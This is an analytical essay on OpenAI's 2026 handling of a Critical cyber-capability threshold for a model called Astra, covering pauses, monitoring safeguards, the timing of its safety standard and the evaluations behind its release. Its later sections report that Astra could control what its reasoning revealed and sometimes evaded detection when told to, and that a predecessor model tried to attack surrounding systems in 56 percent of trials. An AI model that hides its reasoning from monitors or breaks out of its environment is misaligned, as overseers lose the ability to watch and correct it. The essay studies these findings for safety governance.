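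On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgment. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

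OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new safeguards on 18 August. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. Automated monitors examined the model's actions and, where possible, its reasoning. If they detected a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alerted the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected those teams to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

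This trigger is well designed because doubt is enough to cause a pause, so the people on duty don't have to prove that something is wrong. The monitoring was also expensive. OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, or about $2 million for every $10 million.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning to customers that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

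Astra went on general release two days later, 27 days after the first alarm. OpenAI at first limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when asked to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. These figures measure what the model does for people who ask directly, so they are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could get it to do.

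### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI paused several kinds of work at different times, and some of the longest pauses began before it suspected that Astra was Critical. The table below mentions reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and OpenAI rewards good results.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
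| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | After the same incident | After two weeks, at a smaller scale |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | 7 August | As each project met the controls; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not announced | Still on hold on 1 September |

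The two-week pause was therefore mainly a response to an accident. OpenAI writes in the system card that it introduced strict controls after the Hugging Face incident and only "soon after" determined that Astra might be Critical. The company would presumably have stopped that training even if the Framework had no threshold.

Because of the threshold, OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra, monitored all of Astra's tool use instead of only training and tests, and paused projects that fell short of the new controls. Work that already met the controls could continue after 7 August, and OpenAI moved safety research into the secure systems first.

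Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt depends on when OpenAI specified the Critical standard. If it had done so by 7 August, it needed to stop only the projects that did not meet the standard. Otherwise, the Framework required it to halt everything. OpenAI could also argue that a model for which it "cannot rule out" Critical had not yet reached the threshold. That is correct on a narrow reading, but the Framework also calls for safeguards while developing any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

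### When OpenAI wrote the Critical standard

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident and had begun implementing them. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. So it wrote the rules that applied to Astra in roughly the same weeks that it was testing the model and preparing to release it.

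OpenAI had had almost 16 months to specify a Critical standard in advance. The April 2025 Framework required it to halt until it had done so, and GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the level just below Critical in February 2026. Much of what OpenAI introduced in August, such as isolating risky work from the internet and encrypting the model's files, was ordinary security practice that it could have specified earlier.

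OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The Hugging Face incident revealed weaknesses OpenAI's staff had not known about, and a standard from 2025 would probably have missed some of them. But even an incomplete standard would have given outsiders something to compare with the safeguards OpenAI chose in 2026. The company could then have publicly added to the standard as it learned more.

The August and September posts describe the protections OpenAI gave Astra, but they don't set a general standard that another Critical model would have to meet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Framework. OpenAI was still promising that update, which it had once expected to finish before any model came this close to Critical.

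OpenAI also changed some of its tests for Critical biological ability at the time of the release, retiring two and adding three. It preliminarily set the passing scores for the new tests itself, partly on the basis of a survey of 14 outside experts, which could look suspicious. But the change did not affect the outcome. Astra scored zero on one of the retired tests, where identifying the protein that would bind to a target in at least 30 percent of cases would have counted as a warning, and it stayed below the warning level on all the new tests. OpenAI published the results of the old tests one last time, which is a simple way to show that a redefinition did not decide the outcome.

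### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The group and the leadership are both part of the company that was about to sell the model. OpenAI published a summary of the report and withheld details that might help attackers.

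There was also some doubt about the staff behind these judgments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times article reporting that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The 2023 Framework made the team responsible for evaluations and for monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. The 2025 version no longer assigns it these duties by name, so OpenAI could reorganize the team without amending the Framework.

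Four private companies tried to defeat the system's safeguards and found no weakness that met the criteria for a serious one. That is useful evidence, but OpenAI set those criteria, and none of the companies had the authority to stop the release.

The results on monitoring were less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, although it was less likely to break security restrictions. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also concluded before the release that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring worked overall.

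OpenAI relied more on evidence that Astra would not try to evade its monitors. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, whereas Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that even if a model never fails such tests, this does not establish that it is reliable in other settings. It also expanded its discussion of whether Astra could tell when it was being tested. An independent decision-maker might have considered these limitations before the launch and asked for longer trials, or might have accepted OpenAI's conclusion.

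### Whether Astra deserved the rating

OpenAI had a commercial reason to rate Astra as only High, and it could have found evidence for that rating. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. It therefore built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

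Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before its release, found that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because the Critical definition refers to hardened systems, a company that wanted to avoid a pause could have cited this result. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts, who had watched Astra find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

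Irregular's other results were closer to OpenAI's conclusion. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. In a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra completed nine at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's.

Irregular measured offensive ability in isolated environments without public internet access, so these results provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards keep criminals from using Astra.

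### Did the trigger work?

On a favorable reading, OpenAI did roughly what a company with a capability threshold should do. It acted on suspicion rather than proof, told the public the next day, and gave its model an inconvenient rating when it could have used some of the evidence to argue for a lower one. It accepted delays and a large computing bill. It also withheld the most dangerous functions from ordinary customers, though security companies would pay for them.

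Critics can reply that OpenAI set the conditions for ending a halt only after the halt had been triggered. In April 2025 it had defined Critical and promised to halt, but it had not said what would allow work to resume. It decided that in August 2026, when each additional week of caution delayed its best model. The same leadership then judged that the conditions had been met.

Both readings fit the facts because they concern different parts of the trigger. The threshold worked well, as it was specific enough for OpenAI's staff to recognize the danger within days. The consequence of crossing it was weak. No outsider could have said on 7 August what OpenAI had to do before releasing Astra, so none could say on 3 September that it had fallen short.

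The weak consequence of a Critical rating may help explain why OpenAI rated Astra honestly. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic's staff would find it easier to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if this did not force the company to stop for years. OpenAI's leaders knew that the halt would last only until they had specified a standard and met it, so declaring Astra Critical meant a delay of weeks. It is much less certain that they would have declared it Critical if the Framework had required, say, six months of outside testing.

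The delay may have lasted only 27 days because OpenAI was well prepared to meet a demanding standard. It had many engineers working on the safeguards and had begun after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may also have chosen a standard it could meet in time for its launch. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, so the short delay does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

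The Framework revision that OpenAI promised in August could make the next case easier to judge. OpenAI could publish the controls it required for Astra as a minimum for every later Critical model, name an outside body to confirm that each model meets them, and allow changes to the minimum only before it begins testing a new model. OpenAI would then face a harder choice if a Critical model failed one of those requirements a week before launch.
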